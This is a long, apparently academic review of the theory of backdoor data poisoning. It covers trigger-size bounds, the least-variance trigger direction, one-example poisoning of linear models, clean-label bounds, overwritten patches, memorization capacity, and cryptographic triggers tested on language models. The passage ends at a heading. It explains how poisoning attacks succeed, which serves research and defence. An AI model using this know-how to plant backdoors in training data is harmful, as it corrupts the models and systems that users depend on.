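The lower bounds show that some overlap causes errors that more data cannot remove. These bounds depend on g, the lowest density of clean class-1 data within a small ball centred one trigger length from the class average. For squared error, the clean risk is at least φ²K₁g² − K₂√R, and the triggered risk is at least (1 − φ)²K₁g² − K₂√R, with constants K₁ and K₂. Wang and colleagues assume that density falls with distance from the class average in every direction, so a longer trigger lowers both the upper and lower bounds.

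### The least-variance direction

Now suppose each class follows a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, and both classes have the same covariance matrix. If the standard deviation along the trigger's direction is σ, the overlap term becomes

h(s/4) = 2·Pr[Z ≥ s/(4σ)],

where Z is a standard normal variable. Only the ratio of the trigger's length to σ matters, so for a given length the bound is lowest in the direction with the least variance.

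Direction can matter a lot. In the earlier example of two neighbouring pixels, the variance is 1.9 in one direction and 0.1 in the other.

| Trigger length | h(s/4), both brighten | h(s/4), one brightens and one darkens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 11% |
| 4 | 47% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues prove that the least-variance direction minimises the bounds on the two risks, though they state that it minimises the risks themselves. A trigger with a lower bound does not always have a lower risk, so the proof gives strong guidance about direction but does not rule out a better one.

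### Why the squared length grows with ln n

Suppose an unpoisoned model's risk shrinks like n^(−γ), where a larger γ means faster learning. Along the best direction, clean and triggered data form two bell curves whose centres are s apart. Halfway between them, each curve has fallen to exp(−s²/(8σ²)) of its peak, which is a rough measure of the overlap. Extra data can't remove this overlap, so for the attack to keep up with a clean model the attacker needs

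exp(−s²/(8σ²)) ≤ n^(−γ), or s² ≥ 8γσ² ln n.

The proof by Wang and colleagues gives conditions of the same form as the rough estimate, with different constants. An attack succeeds if s² is at least 32γσ² ln n and fails if s² is below 2γσ² ln n. The rough estimate's constant, 8, lies between these two. The two proven bounds on s differ by a factor of four, so the theorem establishes the threshold's growth with ln n much more precisely than its value. The general lower bound contains √R, but the Gaussian proof uses R. Keeping the square root would lower the failure constant without changing the growth with ln n.

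It grows very slowly:

| Training examples | ln n | √(ln n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 |
| 50,000 | 10.8 | 3.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 4.55 |

If the training set grows from a thousand examples to a million, the trigger needs to be only 41% longer. But the attacker also has to poison a thousand times as many examples, because the theorem assumes a fixed poisoned fraction φ.

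The formula is unsuitable for calculating trigger sizes for real photographs. Wang and colleagues mention a typical rate for general-purpose learners, γ = 2/(p + 2), where p is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so γ ≈ 0.00065. With 50,000 images, even the larger constant then requires a trigger of only about 0.47σ, which would leave the clean and triggered data almost completely mixed. The attack still counts as successful because the standard is so low. At that rate, a million times more data would reduce a clean model's risk by less than 1%. Real networks learn photographs far faster, and the theorem doesn't supply their γ.

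The result rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker adds exactly the same vector to every poisoned training input and every attacked test input, with no clipping.
- The poisoned fraction stays fixed as n grows.
- Clean data are Gaussian. Wang and colleagues say the proof can be adapted to other distributions whose density falls steadily away from the average.
- The learner masters the poisoned mixture as quickly as it would master clean data, up to a constant factor.
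- The loss changes smoothly enough with the model's output, as squared error does.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about learning speed. Wang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the clean and poisoned problems usually belong to the same general class. But a faint trigger forces the model's output to change from 1 to 0 over a short distance, and a sharp change is harder to learn from a limited dataset.

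### Directions that clean data never use

If clean data have no variation in some direction, such as the corner pixel of an MNIST digit, which is always black, then h is zero for every positive s. The overlap terms vanish, and the risks are at most R/(1 − φ) and R/φ. For a fixed φ, both bounds shrink in proportion to R, so a trigger of any positive size in that direction succeeds.

Wang and colleagues use this result to explain why attacks can work with triggers too faint to see. They also prove a similar result for generative models, which produce images or translations, for example, rather than labels.

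The "any positive size" result describes what happens as n goes to infinity. Lin and colleagues' model failed to learn a white square at opacity 0.05 in the black MNIST corner. That doesn't contradict the theorem, since a learner with more data might have learned the trigger, but an attacker can't use the theorem to predict what will work on a dataset of a given size. For instance, a learner that averages over nearby examples can't separate two groups until its averaging distance is smaller than the gap between them.

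The theorem also requires a straight direction along which clean inputs do not vary. Wang and colleagues note that high-dimensional data often have a low-dimensional structure, but a curved structure can be low-dimensional and still lack such a direction. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, yet its points vary along every direction in the plane. Similarly, photographs may occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images and still vary at least a little along every direction.

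### A test in two dimensions

Wang and colleagues checked the Gaussian theory with simulated data. Class 1 was centred at (−3, 0) and class 0 at (3, 0), with a variance of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. They drew 100 training examples, set φ to 0.2, and tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at angles of 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° and 180° to the line from class 0 to class 1. The learner was a kernel smoother, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of nearby training examples. They measured its error on 1,000 test inputs and repeated each experiment 20 times.

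Longer triggers lowered the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The triggered error varied a lot with the trigger's angle and was lowest at 90° (vertical), where the variance is smallest. The clean error varied less, but was higher when the trigger pointed towards class 1.

Results are poor at small angles because the trigger moves class-0 inputs towards class 1 while keeping their label at 0. At 0°, a trigger of length 5 moves the average class-0 input from (3, 0) to (−2, 0), close to the centre of class 1. The upper bounds don't cover this case because the class averages are 6 apart, and at that distance the bounds require a trigger length of at least 24 at 0° and about 17 at 45°. These lengths are far greater than any Wang and colleagues tried.

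With two input values, the typical learning rate is γ = 1/2. For this dataset, the theorem's constants would then mean that the attack certainly fails below a trigger length of about 1.5 and certainly succeeds above about 6.1. Two of the three lengths tested are between these values. These figures are only a guide, because the theorem is about squared error at large n, while the simulation had 100 examples and counted wrong labels.

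The simulation agrees with the theory, but it doesn't isolate the effect of variance. The vertical direction has the least variance and is also the only one tested that moves inputs neither towards nor away from the other class. A simulation that separates the two explanations would need at least three dimensions, so that two directions perpendicular to the line between the classes could have different variances.

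### One poisoned example

All these results assume a fixed poisoned fraction φ, so the number of poisoned examples must grow with the dataset. Wang and colleagues left open whether an attack can succeed as φ shrinks to zero. Their triggered bound does little to answer that question, because with one poisoned example among n, φ is 1/n and the bound multiplies R by n.

Peinemann and colleagues prove that one example can be enough for linear models. A linear classifier gives each input x a score fᵀx, where f is a list of weights, and chooses the label +1 or −1 by the sign of the score. Training finds the f that minimises

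½‖f‖² + w·Σ max(0, 1 − y·fᵀx),

where y is the example's label, the sum runs over the training examples, and w sets how much training errors count. The first term keeps the weights small. The second penalises every example that does not score at least 1 on the correct side.

The attacker draws a random direction u of length 1 and adds a single training example, the vector ru, with the label +1, where r is the training strength. At test time, the attacker adds B·ru to an input, where B is the largest absolute score the model can give a clean input. The test strength is therefore B times the training strength.

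To see why this works, suppose the trained model gives the poisoned example a score below 1. The example still incurs a penalty, so it pulls the weights in its own direction with a strength of wr² (measuring each pull by its product with ru). Two things can resist it. If each clean input has a length of at most L and the cosine of its angle to u is at most τ in size, the n clean examples together resist with at most wnτLr. The penalty on the weights resists with less than 1. If

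wr² > wnτLr + 1,

the poisoned example wins, so changing the weights would reduce the loss. But training has already found the minimum, which is a contradiction. The poisoned example must therefore score at least 1. Solving for r gives

r > ½[nτL + √(n²τ²L² + 4/w)].

Adding B copies of the poisoned example to any input at test time raises its score by at least B. A clean input that scored −B therefore scores at least 0, which is the boundary for the attacker's label.

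The bound is roughly nτL when n is large. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, a random direction very probably has a cosine below τ = 0.1 with every image, which makes r about 5,000 times the length of the longest clean image. The proof requires such a large example because it covers the worst case, in which all 50,000 clean examples counteract it.

In practice, many clean examples pull the model in opposite directions, and those it already classifies with enough margin don't pull it at all. Peinemann and colleagues tested one-example attacks on seven datasets, using linear models for some and neural networks for others. In the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input, with at most a modest drop in accuracy on clean inputs. For a network that separated vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer, as a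 vector, than the longest clean image.

The test trigger for that network was about four times as long as the longest clean image, and longer than the difference between any two valid images. An ordinary image file could not store the triggered image without clipping away most of the trigger. The experiment therefore shows that the mathematics works on real data, but not that an attacker could use this trigger on a photograph.

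The attack is much easier when the trigger lies along an unused direction, meaning one in which every clean input is zero. No clean example then counteracts the trigger, so τ is zero and the bound falls to r > 1/√w, regardless of the dataset's size. The poisoned model also scores every clean input exactly as an unpoisoned model would, because the extra weight lies along that direction. Peinemann and colleagues confirmed this by adding an input value that was zero in all clean data. The two models' predictions on 100 test inputs agreed to two decimal places.

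The classification theorem assumes that training reaches the exact minimum and that the attacker knows n, w, L and B. In an earlier version of the proof, for linear regression, the attacker chose the direction and needed to know the average and variance of the clean data's total length along it. Regression predicts a number instead of a label, so the attacker keeps the trigger's direction fixed but has to tune its test strength to each input, ideally by querying the model.

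Peinemann and colleagues also extend the result to ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, if the layers are very wide, have no constant terms and stay close to their random starting weights. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. An image plus a huge trigger therefore produces the same output, up to scale, as a scaled-down trigger plus a faint trace of the image. In this proof, the backdoor works because the trigger is so much larger than the image that the image has little effect on the output.

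### Many small changes or one large one

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derive a formula that connects the two approaches. They study linear regression on random inputs with a variance of 1 in every direction, half labelled +1 and half −1. The attacker takes some of the inputs labelled −1, making up a fraction φ of the whole dataset, adds αv to each and changes the label to +1. With almost no penalty on the weights, and with more examples than input values, the average output for a test input with the same trigger is

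2α²φ/(1 + α²φ).

The factor of 2 looks like a mistake, because it makes the average output 2 for a very strong trigger, although every poisoned example has the label +1. A direct calculation gives α²φ/(1 + α²φ). With or without the factor of 2, strength and poisoned fraction matter only through the product α²φ, so a trigger ten times as strong has the same effect with a hundredth of the poisoned fraction.

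For a dataset of 50,000 examples, these attacks all have α²φ = 1:

| Poisoned examples | Strength of each | Total squared change |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 5 | 100 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 224 | 50,000 |

The corrected formula gives an average output of 0.5 in each case. If the inputs have 3,072 values, a typical clean input has a length of about 55. The single poisoned example would be four times that long, and each of the 500 smaller changes would be less than a fifth of that length. Inspecting a few random examples would probably miss the single large change, but a simple check for unusually long inputs would find it.

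If the clean data have standard deviation σ along the trigger, the same calculation gives an output of α²φ/(σ² + α²φ), which reaches 0.5 when the trigger's strength is σ/√φ. As in Wang and colleagues' result, a trigger's size matters relative to the spread of clean data in its direction. But with φ fixed, the linear threshold doesn't grow with the dataset size n, while theirs grows with √(ln n).

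The two results differ because they involve different goals and different learners. In linear regression, the attacker only has to push the output past a fixed line. Wang and colleagues require the attack's errors to keep shrinking as fast as a clean model's, so the overlap has to keep shrinking too. A linear model must also use the same weight along the trigger's direction for clean and triggered inputs, whereas a flexible model can learn a separate rule for the region where triggered inputs fall.

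The success rate depends on how much the outputs vary from input to input, as well as on their average. Granziol and Flynn calculate this variation and predict that, for small φ, the success rate rises in proportion to φ before levelling off. Their experiments on MNIST and ImageNet showed the same general pattern of a steep rise followed by a plateau. The exact formula assumes a much narrower setting: random inputs with equal variance in all directions, a linear model, and the same trigger strength in training and testing.

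### Clean-label attacks

In *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove bounds for attacks that leave the labels correct. They write a triggered image as x + P(x), where the change P(x) can differ from image to image, and use the same P in training and testing. A fixed added trigger is the special case where P(x) is the same for every image.

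Their bound on clean error holds for any such trigger. If the attacker poisons a randomly chosen share q of the target class, the error on new clean images is at most

(4 − 2q)/(1 − q) × (error on the poisoned training set) + a remainder that shrinks like 1/√n.

The multiplier is 4.2 at q = 10%, 6 at 50% and 22 at 90%. It becomes infinite when the attacker poisons the entire class, because the network then has no clean examples of that class to learn from.

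The remainder grows with the network's width and depth, which makes this bound uninformative for networks of realistic size. For a network 64 units wide and 10 layers deep that sorts 50,000 images into ten classes, the remainder is about 9 before including an unspecified constant, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound shows that clean error becomes small with enough data, but it doesn't give the amount needed.

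Bounding the triggered error is harder, because the training set contains no triggered images from other classes. Yu and colleagues compare the poisoned network with one trained on clean data, and impose three conditions:

- On target-class images, the trigger stops the clean network from recognising the correct class.
- The changes P(x) for other classes resemble those for the target class.
- The difference between the two networks' scores for the target class is about the same for the trigger alone as for the trigger on top of an image.

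If the poisoned network fits its training data well, it labels triggered target-class images correctly. The clean network can't, so the poisoned network must be using the trigger. The other two conditions then extend this response to images from other classes. The first condition has the same purpose as the distortions in Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack.

A fixed added trigger meets the resemblance condition exactly, because P(x) is the same for every class. The other two conditions depend on the networks as well as the trigger, and are harder to check for a model the attacker hasn't seen. The bound for triggered images also includes the poisoned network's training loss divided by q, so the guarantee is again weaker when the poisoned share is small.

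The bounds contain no norm, so they give no minimum trigger size. Size matters only indirectly, because a very faint trigger usually won't stop the clean network from recognising the image unless the attacker designs it for that purpose. Wang and colleagues say that their method, which does measure size, extends to clean-label attacks, but they outline the argument without deriving a threshold.

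## What has been proved about overwritten patches and arbitrary triggers?

There is far less theory about overwritten patches than about added triggers. *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) models overwriting directly and proves that a small network learns the patch. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) allows almost any trigger and determines when a backdoor is possible.

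### A model of overwriting

Li and Liu divide an image into P blocks that don't overlap, each a list of d numbers. One block shows the object. It contains u, one of K possible feature vectors, if the label is +1, and −u if the label is −1. A second block contains strong random noise, and the remaining blocks are background with weaker noise. The attacker picks a background block, replaces its contents with the trigger vector v and changes the image's label to the target label.

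The network has two layers. Each channel in the first layer applies one filter to every block in turn. A response z between −1 and 1 becomes z³/3, and outside that range the output grows linearly. The second layer sums these outputs, and the sign of the sum is the predicted label. Because the network treats all blocks alike, a trigger learned in one background block works in any other. Real networks are more sensitive to position. *BackdoorBench* found that a patch learned in a top corner failed at the bottom of the image.

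### A race between the trigger and the features

Training starts from small random weights of scale σ₀, so the first response to the trigger is about σ₀‖v‖. The slope of z³/3 is z², which means that gradient descent strengthens a weak response g at a speed proportional to g². Growth is slow at first and then very fast. For the trigger, ignoring constants,

g′ = φ‖v‖²g², with g(0) = σ₀‖v‖.

The factor φ appears because only the poisoned images contain the trigger, and ‖v‖² because moving the weights along v raises the response in proportion to ‖v‖². Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned the trigger. With n training images, n_p of them poisoned, this is

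T_v = n / (n_p σ₀‖v‖³).

The same calculation applies to the features, but each one appears in only a K-th of the images. The time to learn them is

T_u = nK / ((n − n_p) σ₀‖u‖³).

Li and Liu ignore the poisoned images' effect on the features, which is harmful but small when n_p is much smaller than n.

Suppose the attacker poisons 1% of the images and there are ten features. The ratio T_v/T_u is then 9.9 divided by the cube of ‖v‖/‖u‖:

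| Trigger norm ÷ feature norm | Time to learn the trigger ÷ time to learn the features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 1.24 |
| 2.15 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.37 |

The network learns the trigger first if the trigger's norm is more than about 2.15 times the feature norm. With a hundred features, each feature appears in about as many images as the trigger does, so the network learns both at the same time when their norms are equal. Varied classes are therefore easier to attack in this model.

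By this cube law, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many images needs a trigger 4.6 times as strong to keep the same lead. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives similar laws for an added trigger αv. For the same cut in φ, the trigger must be 10 times as strong in a linear model, as in Granziol and Flynn's formula, but only 3.2 times as strong in a model with one quadratic feature aligned to the trigger. The exponents aren't directly comparable with Li and Liu's, because Seddik and Seddik's laws concern the attack success rate and Li and Liu's concerns the order of learning. Both analyses suggest, though, that when few images are poisoned, a network able to learn new features can be attacked with a weaker trigger than a linear model can.

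Learning the trigger first doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because a triggered image from another class still contains a feature that pushes the score towards the true label, and the trigger has to outweigh it. Li and Liu show that training on the false labels keeps the network's response to the trigger stronger than its response to the feature. If the two became equal, the network would start failing to predict the false labels on poisoned images, and the resulting loss would strengthen the response to the trigger and limit the response to the feature.

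### What the theorem requires

The formal theorem sets ‖u‖ = 1 and requires n_p‖v‖² to exceed n/K by a factor that grows without limit as the problem gets larger. Under these conditions, a network trained on the poisoned data has high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate, with probability approaching 1. A network trained on clean data classifies almost all triggered images correctly, so the trigger's effect comes from the poisoned training data.

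The formal condition uses the square of the trigger's norm where the rough analysis uses the cube, which makes it stricter for triggers longer than a feature. If we ignore the growing factor, the example with 1% poison and ten features now needs a trigger norm above √10 ≈ 3.16.

Real datasets don't come close to meeting some of the theorem's other conditions. The trigger must be at right angles to every feature, and nP²K must be much smaller than √d. For 6,000 images of 16 blocks with ten features, nP²K is about 15 million, so each block would need more than 200 trillion values. The theorem therefore isn't a safe basis for calculating a trigger size, though the race it describes may still occur in ordinary networks.

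The analysis of learning times also sets all noise to zero, so every background block is blank and replacing it with v is the same as adding v. The theorem includes noise, so overwriting does erase something, but the proof shows that the network's response to the noise stays too small to matter. The attacker never covers the object or a background that helps to identify it, such as the sky behind an aeroplane, although overwriting differs most from adding in those cases.

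### Testing the race on photographs

Li and Liu trained networks to tell zeros from fives in MNIST and aeroplanes from birds in CIFAR-10. The table shows the smallest poisoned fraction they tried at which a BadNets patch succeeded more than 95% of the time, with the number of poisoned images in brackets.

| Training images | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | none up to 10% | 4% (80) |
| 4,000 | 4% (160) | 3% (120) |
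| 6,000 | 3% (180) | 3% (180) |
| 8,000 | 2% (160) | 2% (160) |
| 10,000 | 2% (200) | 1% (100) |

Li and Liu's condition on n_p depends on the fraction n_p/n, so it implies that the required percentage should stay the same as the dataset grows. The percentage fell instead, though Li and Liu read this as support for their condition. The required number of poisoned images stayed roughly the same, probably because every network trained for a fixed number of passes through its data, 80 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. If training used small batches, as is usual, a larger dataset meant more weight updates, which allow the network to learn a rarer trigger. The smallest MNIST set doesn't fit this explanation, because 200 poisoned images out of 2,000 gave only 69% success.

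They varied the trigger's strength by blending the patch with the image underneath, because shrinking v would have turned the patch black, and a black patch on a colour photograph can itself be a trigger. The theory is limited here because ‖v‖ is the norm of the pattern alone, while the size of the change also depends on what the pattern covers. The two agree when the background averages zero, as it does in the model.

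With 6,000 images, 10% of them poisoned, a patch at opacity 0.25 had no effect on MNIST but succeeded 88% of the time on CIFAR-10. At opacity 0.5, it succeeded at least about 99% of the time on both. On MNIST, lowering the opacity from 1 to 0.5 nearly doubled the training needed for success to stay above 95%, from 13 passes to 25. Because the corner of an MNIST image is black, halving the opacity halves the trigger's norm, and the cube law predicts that this should increase training eightfold. The experiment therefore supports the law's direction but not its exponent, although the network had a different design from the one in the theory and 95% success is a different milestone from the theory's.

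A trigger in all four corners needed fewer poisoned images than a single patch. With 6,000 images and 1% poisoned, it succeeded 73% of the time on MNIST and 94% on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.3% and 41% for the single patch. The model predicts an advantage of this kind, since four copies of v would cut the learning time to a quarter. One block with twice the norm of v has the same total L2 norm as the four copies, but would cut the time to an eighth. At equal L2 norm, the model therefore predicts faster learning when the change is concentrated in one block, which the experiments didn't test.

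### Replacing tokens in a transformer

A transformer represents each image tile, or each piece of text, as a vector called a token, and attention sets the weight each token gets. *Backdoor Attacks in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Wang and Arora, 2025) studies a model with a single attention unit and two labels. Some tokens carry a signal for the true class and the rest are noise. The attacker replaces some noise tokens with a trigger vector of adjustable strength and flips the label.

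They prove that the attack works if the trigger is strong enough but the poison isn't overwhelming. With T tokens, one combination that satisfies their conditions is a strength that grows in proportion to T and a poisoned fraction that shrinks in proportion to 1/T². Their experiments on artificial data, with one signal token and one trigger token, show what happens on either side:

| Trigger strength | Poisoned fraction | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
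|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 69.1% | 100% |

This theory covers replacement, but the replaced tokens contain nothing useful, like the background blocks in Li and Liu's model. It also assumes that the attacker can scale the trigger vector freely. Someone who inserts a word into a text can choose the word but can't scale its vector, and pixel limits constrain an image tile.

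### Any trigger that keeps the true label

Manoj and Blum use the term "patch function" for any rule that turns one input into another without changing its true label. Stickers, warps and added vectors can all qualify, but a sticker that hides the number on a speed-limit sign doesn't, because nobody could tell the sign's correct label.

There are two labels, and the learner has a fixed class of classifiers that includes a perfect one. It picks whichever makes the fewest training errors. The attacker applies the trigger to random examples from the non-target class, labels them as the target and adds them to the training set.

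The theory is based on the memorization capacity of a family of classifiers. This is the largest number k of separate, non-empty sets of inputs that the family can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the perfect classifier on clean data with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant sets are those that a permitted trigger can produce from the non-target class. If the capacity is at least 1, some classifier in the family labels clean data perfectly and gives every triggered input the attacker's label. A capacity of k allows k triggers at once, each with its own label.

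A nonzero capacity is enough for an attack because a classifier with the backdoor then fits both the clean and the poisoned examples without error. The learner therefore chooses a classifier with no training errors, and with enough poisoned examples, any such classifier almost always responds to the trigger. A nonzero capacity is also necessary. Since the perfect classifier already gives triggered inputs their true label, a capacity of zero means that no classifier can give them all the attacker's label without getting some share of clean data wrong, and a large enough clean training set will reveal those errors.

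The number of poisoned examples needed doesn't grow with the clean dataset, so the poisoned fraction φ can shrink towards zero, unlike in Wang and colleagues' theorems. The number needed is roughly the VC dimension divided by the permitted failure rate. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class of classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier of MNIST digits, the VC dimension is about 784, so a 5% failure rate requires about 16,000 poisoned examples, ignoring constant factors. Li and Liu needed 200 or fewer on larger MNIST training sets. Such worst-case counts are even less informative for neural networks, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge.

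Both results depend on whether the model class can express an extra rule, regardless of the trigger's size, and neither involves a norm.

### When a linear classifier has room for a backdoor

A three-pixel image shows how the theory can cover overwriting. Suppose the first two pixels always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 0.9, and the label is positive if the third is brighter than 0.5. The attacker overwrites the first pixel with white, which has a value of 1. Now take the classifier with the score

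(x₃ − 0.5) + 10(x₁ − x₂).

On clean images the second term is zero, so every answer is correct. On triggered images x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.1, so the second term is at least 1 and the answer is always positive. The same linear rule works on every triggered image, even though the trigger changes the first pixel by anything from 0.1 to 1, depending on the image.

Manoj and Blum prove that if clean data occupy an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, linear classifiers have a capacity of at least d − s for added triggers. Each unused direction can hold a separate trigger. If 784-pixel images spanned only 700 dimensions, there would be room for at least 84 triggers.

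In the second example, the capacity is zero. The classifiers are linear with boundaries through the origin. Clean data fill a convex region around the origin, and every small ball in that region has positive probability. Tilting the boundary even slightly would misclassify a wedge of clean inputs, so a classifier cannot learn a backdoor and still classify all clean data correctly.

This all-or-nothing standard is stricter than an attacker needs, because a real attacker can accept a few errors on clean inputs. A linear classifier also has zero capacity on Gaussian data that vary in every direction, yet Granziol and Flynn calculate that a strong added trigger can still shift a linear model's output on such data.

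A flexible classifier can have room for a backdoor even when clean data fill the whole input space. In a third example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a classifier may switch labels a limited number of times along the line. If the true rule switches once and the learner allows five switches, the capacity is at least two. Two spare switches can change the label at a single point, which clean data hit with probability zero. A trigger that overwrites the entire input with that value then activates the backdoor.

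### Where the proofs assume addition or a small change

Manoj and Blum also show that an attacker can sometimes use a random trigger without knowing anything about the data's subspace. A random vector of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions typically has a component of length about 0.1 in a given 100-dimensional subspace. If all clean inputs are further than that from the decision boundary, adding the vector doesn't change their true labels, and the rest of the vector lies in directions the data doesn't use. The proof requires the trigger to be added to the image. Overwriting pixels with a random patch also removes part of the image, and the proof doesn't limit how far that could move the image towards another class.

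The margin result covers triggers of any form but limits their size. The margin γ is the distance from the best linear boundary to the nearest clean input, and the trigger may change no input by more than γ in L2 norm. Suppose the learner limits the length of its weight vector w to 1/γ and requires each score to be at least 1 or at most −1, depending on the label. To fit both the clean and triggered versions of an input, the score would have to rise by at least 2, from −1 or below to 1 or above. The trigger can raise it by at most ‖w‖γ ≤ 1. The learner therefore can't fit a sufficiently poisoned training set perfectly, so failing to do so is a warning sign of poisoning.

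This result covers an overwritten patch only if the patch's largest change on any image stays within the margin γ. For a white 3×3 patch on CIFAR-10, γ must be at least 5.20 if any image has a black corner.

Adversarial training trains a classifier on the worst permitted change to each example. If the learner knows the full family of possible triggers and has enough data, this training either produces a classifier that resists all of them or gives a high loss, which reveals that the data is poisoned. Manoj and Blum prove that, under similar assumptions, learning a resistant classifier is statistically almost equivalent to finding and deleting enough of the poisoned examples.

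In theory, the family of triggers can include overwritten patches. But the learner has to find the worst trigger for each image, which may be impossible in practice, and the theorem assumes that the VC dimension of the worst-case loss is finite. The cited case for linear classifiers uses added perturbations from a convex, symmetric set. The MNIST test also used small additive perturbations, so it provides little evidence about large opaque patches.

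Yu and colleagues' bound for clean-label attacks can also cover overwriting, but its resemblance condition is then harder to meet. For some fixed λ, any change the trigger makes can be at most λ times as common in other classes as in the target class. A fixed added trigger always meets this condition because it changes every image in the same way. The change an overwritten patch makes depends on the pixels it covers, so the condition restricts how those pixels can differ between classes. If the covered corner is dark in 20% of frog pictures and 5% of bird pictures, λ must be at least 4 for an attack that targets birds. If some frog pictures have corner colours that no bird picture has, no λ is large enough.

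### Triggers too complicated to learn

Manoj and Blum's learner always finds a classifier with the fewest training errors, however much computing that takes. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) studies what happens when computing time is limited. The trigger in Kaneko's paper can be any yes-or-no rule about the input, such as whether a corner contains a certain pattern or whether a text satisfies a secret mathematical test.

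Poisoning can't efficiently install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. To prove this, suppose an attacker can efficiently install a rule by training a model on examples labelled according to it. Anyone with the same labelled examples can run the same training, then predict the rule's answer on a new input by checking whether the backdoor fires. That procedure is an efficient learning algorithm for the rule. A network can therefore have enough memorization capacity for a rule that an attacker can't efficiently install.

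Kaneko tested two rules of the same mathematical form on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, attack success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The result assumes that the rule influences training only through the labels, and that training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs used to test the backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, or who design training inputs around the secret. A fixed sticker is among the easier triggers to detect, because a single filter that matches its pattern can be enough.

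## Do results proved for added triggers hold for overwritten pixels?

The broad conclusions mostly hold for overwritten pixels, but the formulas don't. Whether a trigger adds to an image or overwrites pixels, the attack is stronger when the trigger is easier to tell apart from clean data. The proofs about the trigger size an attacker needs, the best direction and the best training strength assume the trigger shifts every image by the same vector, so they apply exactly to an overwritten patch only if the pixels it covers have the same value in every clean image, as in the black corner of an MNIST digit.

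### What overwriting does to the data

Adding a trigger shifts the distribution of clean images without changing its shape, and the proofs rely on this. In Wang and colleagues' proofs, the density of triggered images at a point x is the clean density at x − η, where η is the trigger. In Flynn and colleagues' model, clean and poisoned examples have Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix C.

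Overwritten pixels no longer vary from image to image. The triggered images therefore have a different covariance matrix from the clean images, which is C with the rows and columns of those pixels set to zero.

Flattening the cloud can still increase the variance in some directions. In the earlier example, two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. Along the direction in which one brightens as the other darkens, clean images have a variance of 0.1. If the attacker overwrites the first pixel, the variance along that direction rises to 0.5, because the second pixel still varies and the first no longer varies with it. A direction with low variance in clean images may therefore have much higher variance in triggered images.

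Overwriting also removes any class information under the patch. In Flynn and colleagues' model, images of the non-target class average −μ, and adding the trigger moves that average to αv − μ. An overwritten patch also deletes the part of −μ that it covers. This probably matters little for a small corner patch. Flynn and colleagues assume that the trigger is almost unrelated to the difference between the classes, and on CIFAR-10 the term that measures this relationship made up only 0.05% of the variance in the model's output. But a sticker over the number on a speed-limit sign hides the evidence for the true label, so it can cause errors even without a backdoor.

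### A one-pixel example

A small calculation shows how much these differences can matter. It is only an illustration, and none of the papers contains it.

Suppose a linear model predicts a label of +1 or −1 by multiplying the value of one pixel by a weight. We measure the pixel from its average, so its mean is 0, and its standard deviation is s. It says nothing about the true class. The attacker puts the trigger in a fraction φ of the training examples and labels them +1. Training then picks the weight with the smallest average squared error, which is the average of pixel times label divided by the average squared pixel. For an added trigger of size α, the weight is

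φα / (s² + φα²).

For a patch that overwrites the pixel with a value c above its average, the weight is

φc / ((1 − φ)s² + φc²).

The formulas differ only by the factor 1 − φ, which appears because the pixel doesn't vary in the poisoned examples. Both weights rise and then fall as the trigger gets stronger. The peak is at s/√φ for addition. Flynn and colleagues' formula for the best training strength gives the same value when the data carry no information about the class and training uses no regularisation (a penalty on large weights). For overwriting, the peak is at s√((1 − φ)/φ). With s = 0.25, the peaks are:

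| Poisoned fraction | Peak for addition | Peak for overwriting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.50 | 2.49 |
| 5% | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| 20% | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

At low poisoned fractions the two peaks almost coincide, but the limits on pixel values prevent a trigger from reaching either one. If the pixel averages 0.45, turning it white in every image raises it by only 0.55 on average. At that strength and 5% poison, the weights are 0.35 for addition and 0.37 for overwriting. Both still increase with strength at that point, so a stronger valid trigger always gives a larger weight.

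A patch with more values can have a larger L2 norm. A 2×2 patch in a colour image has twelve values, and raising each by 0.55 gives a norm of 0.55 × √12 ≈ 1.9. If the twelve values varied independently, the peaks would stay at norms of 1.12 and 1.09, and an attacker could reach them by raising each value by about 0.32.

Real neighbouring pixels brighten and darken together, which increases the variance along a uniform patch and moves the peaks further away. If every pair of the twelve values were equally correlated, a correlation above about 0.19 would put both peaks out of reach. Pixels outside the patch have the opposite effect, because the model can use them to predict the covered pixels. Adding one uncovered neighbour with a correlation of 0.9 to the one-pixel example lowers the peaks to 0.49 for addition and 0.52 for overwriting. Both are within reach, and overwriting has the higher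 peak.

### Similar weights, different success rates

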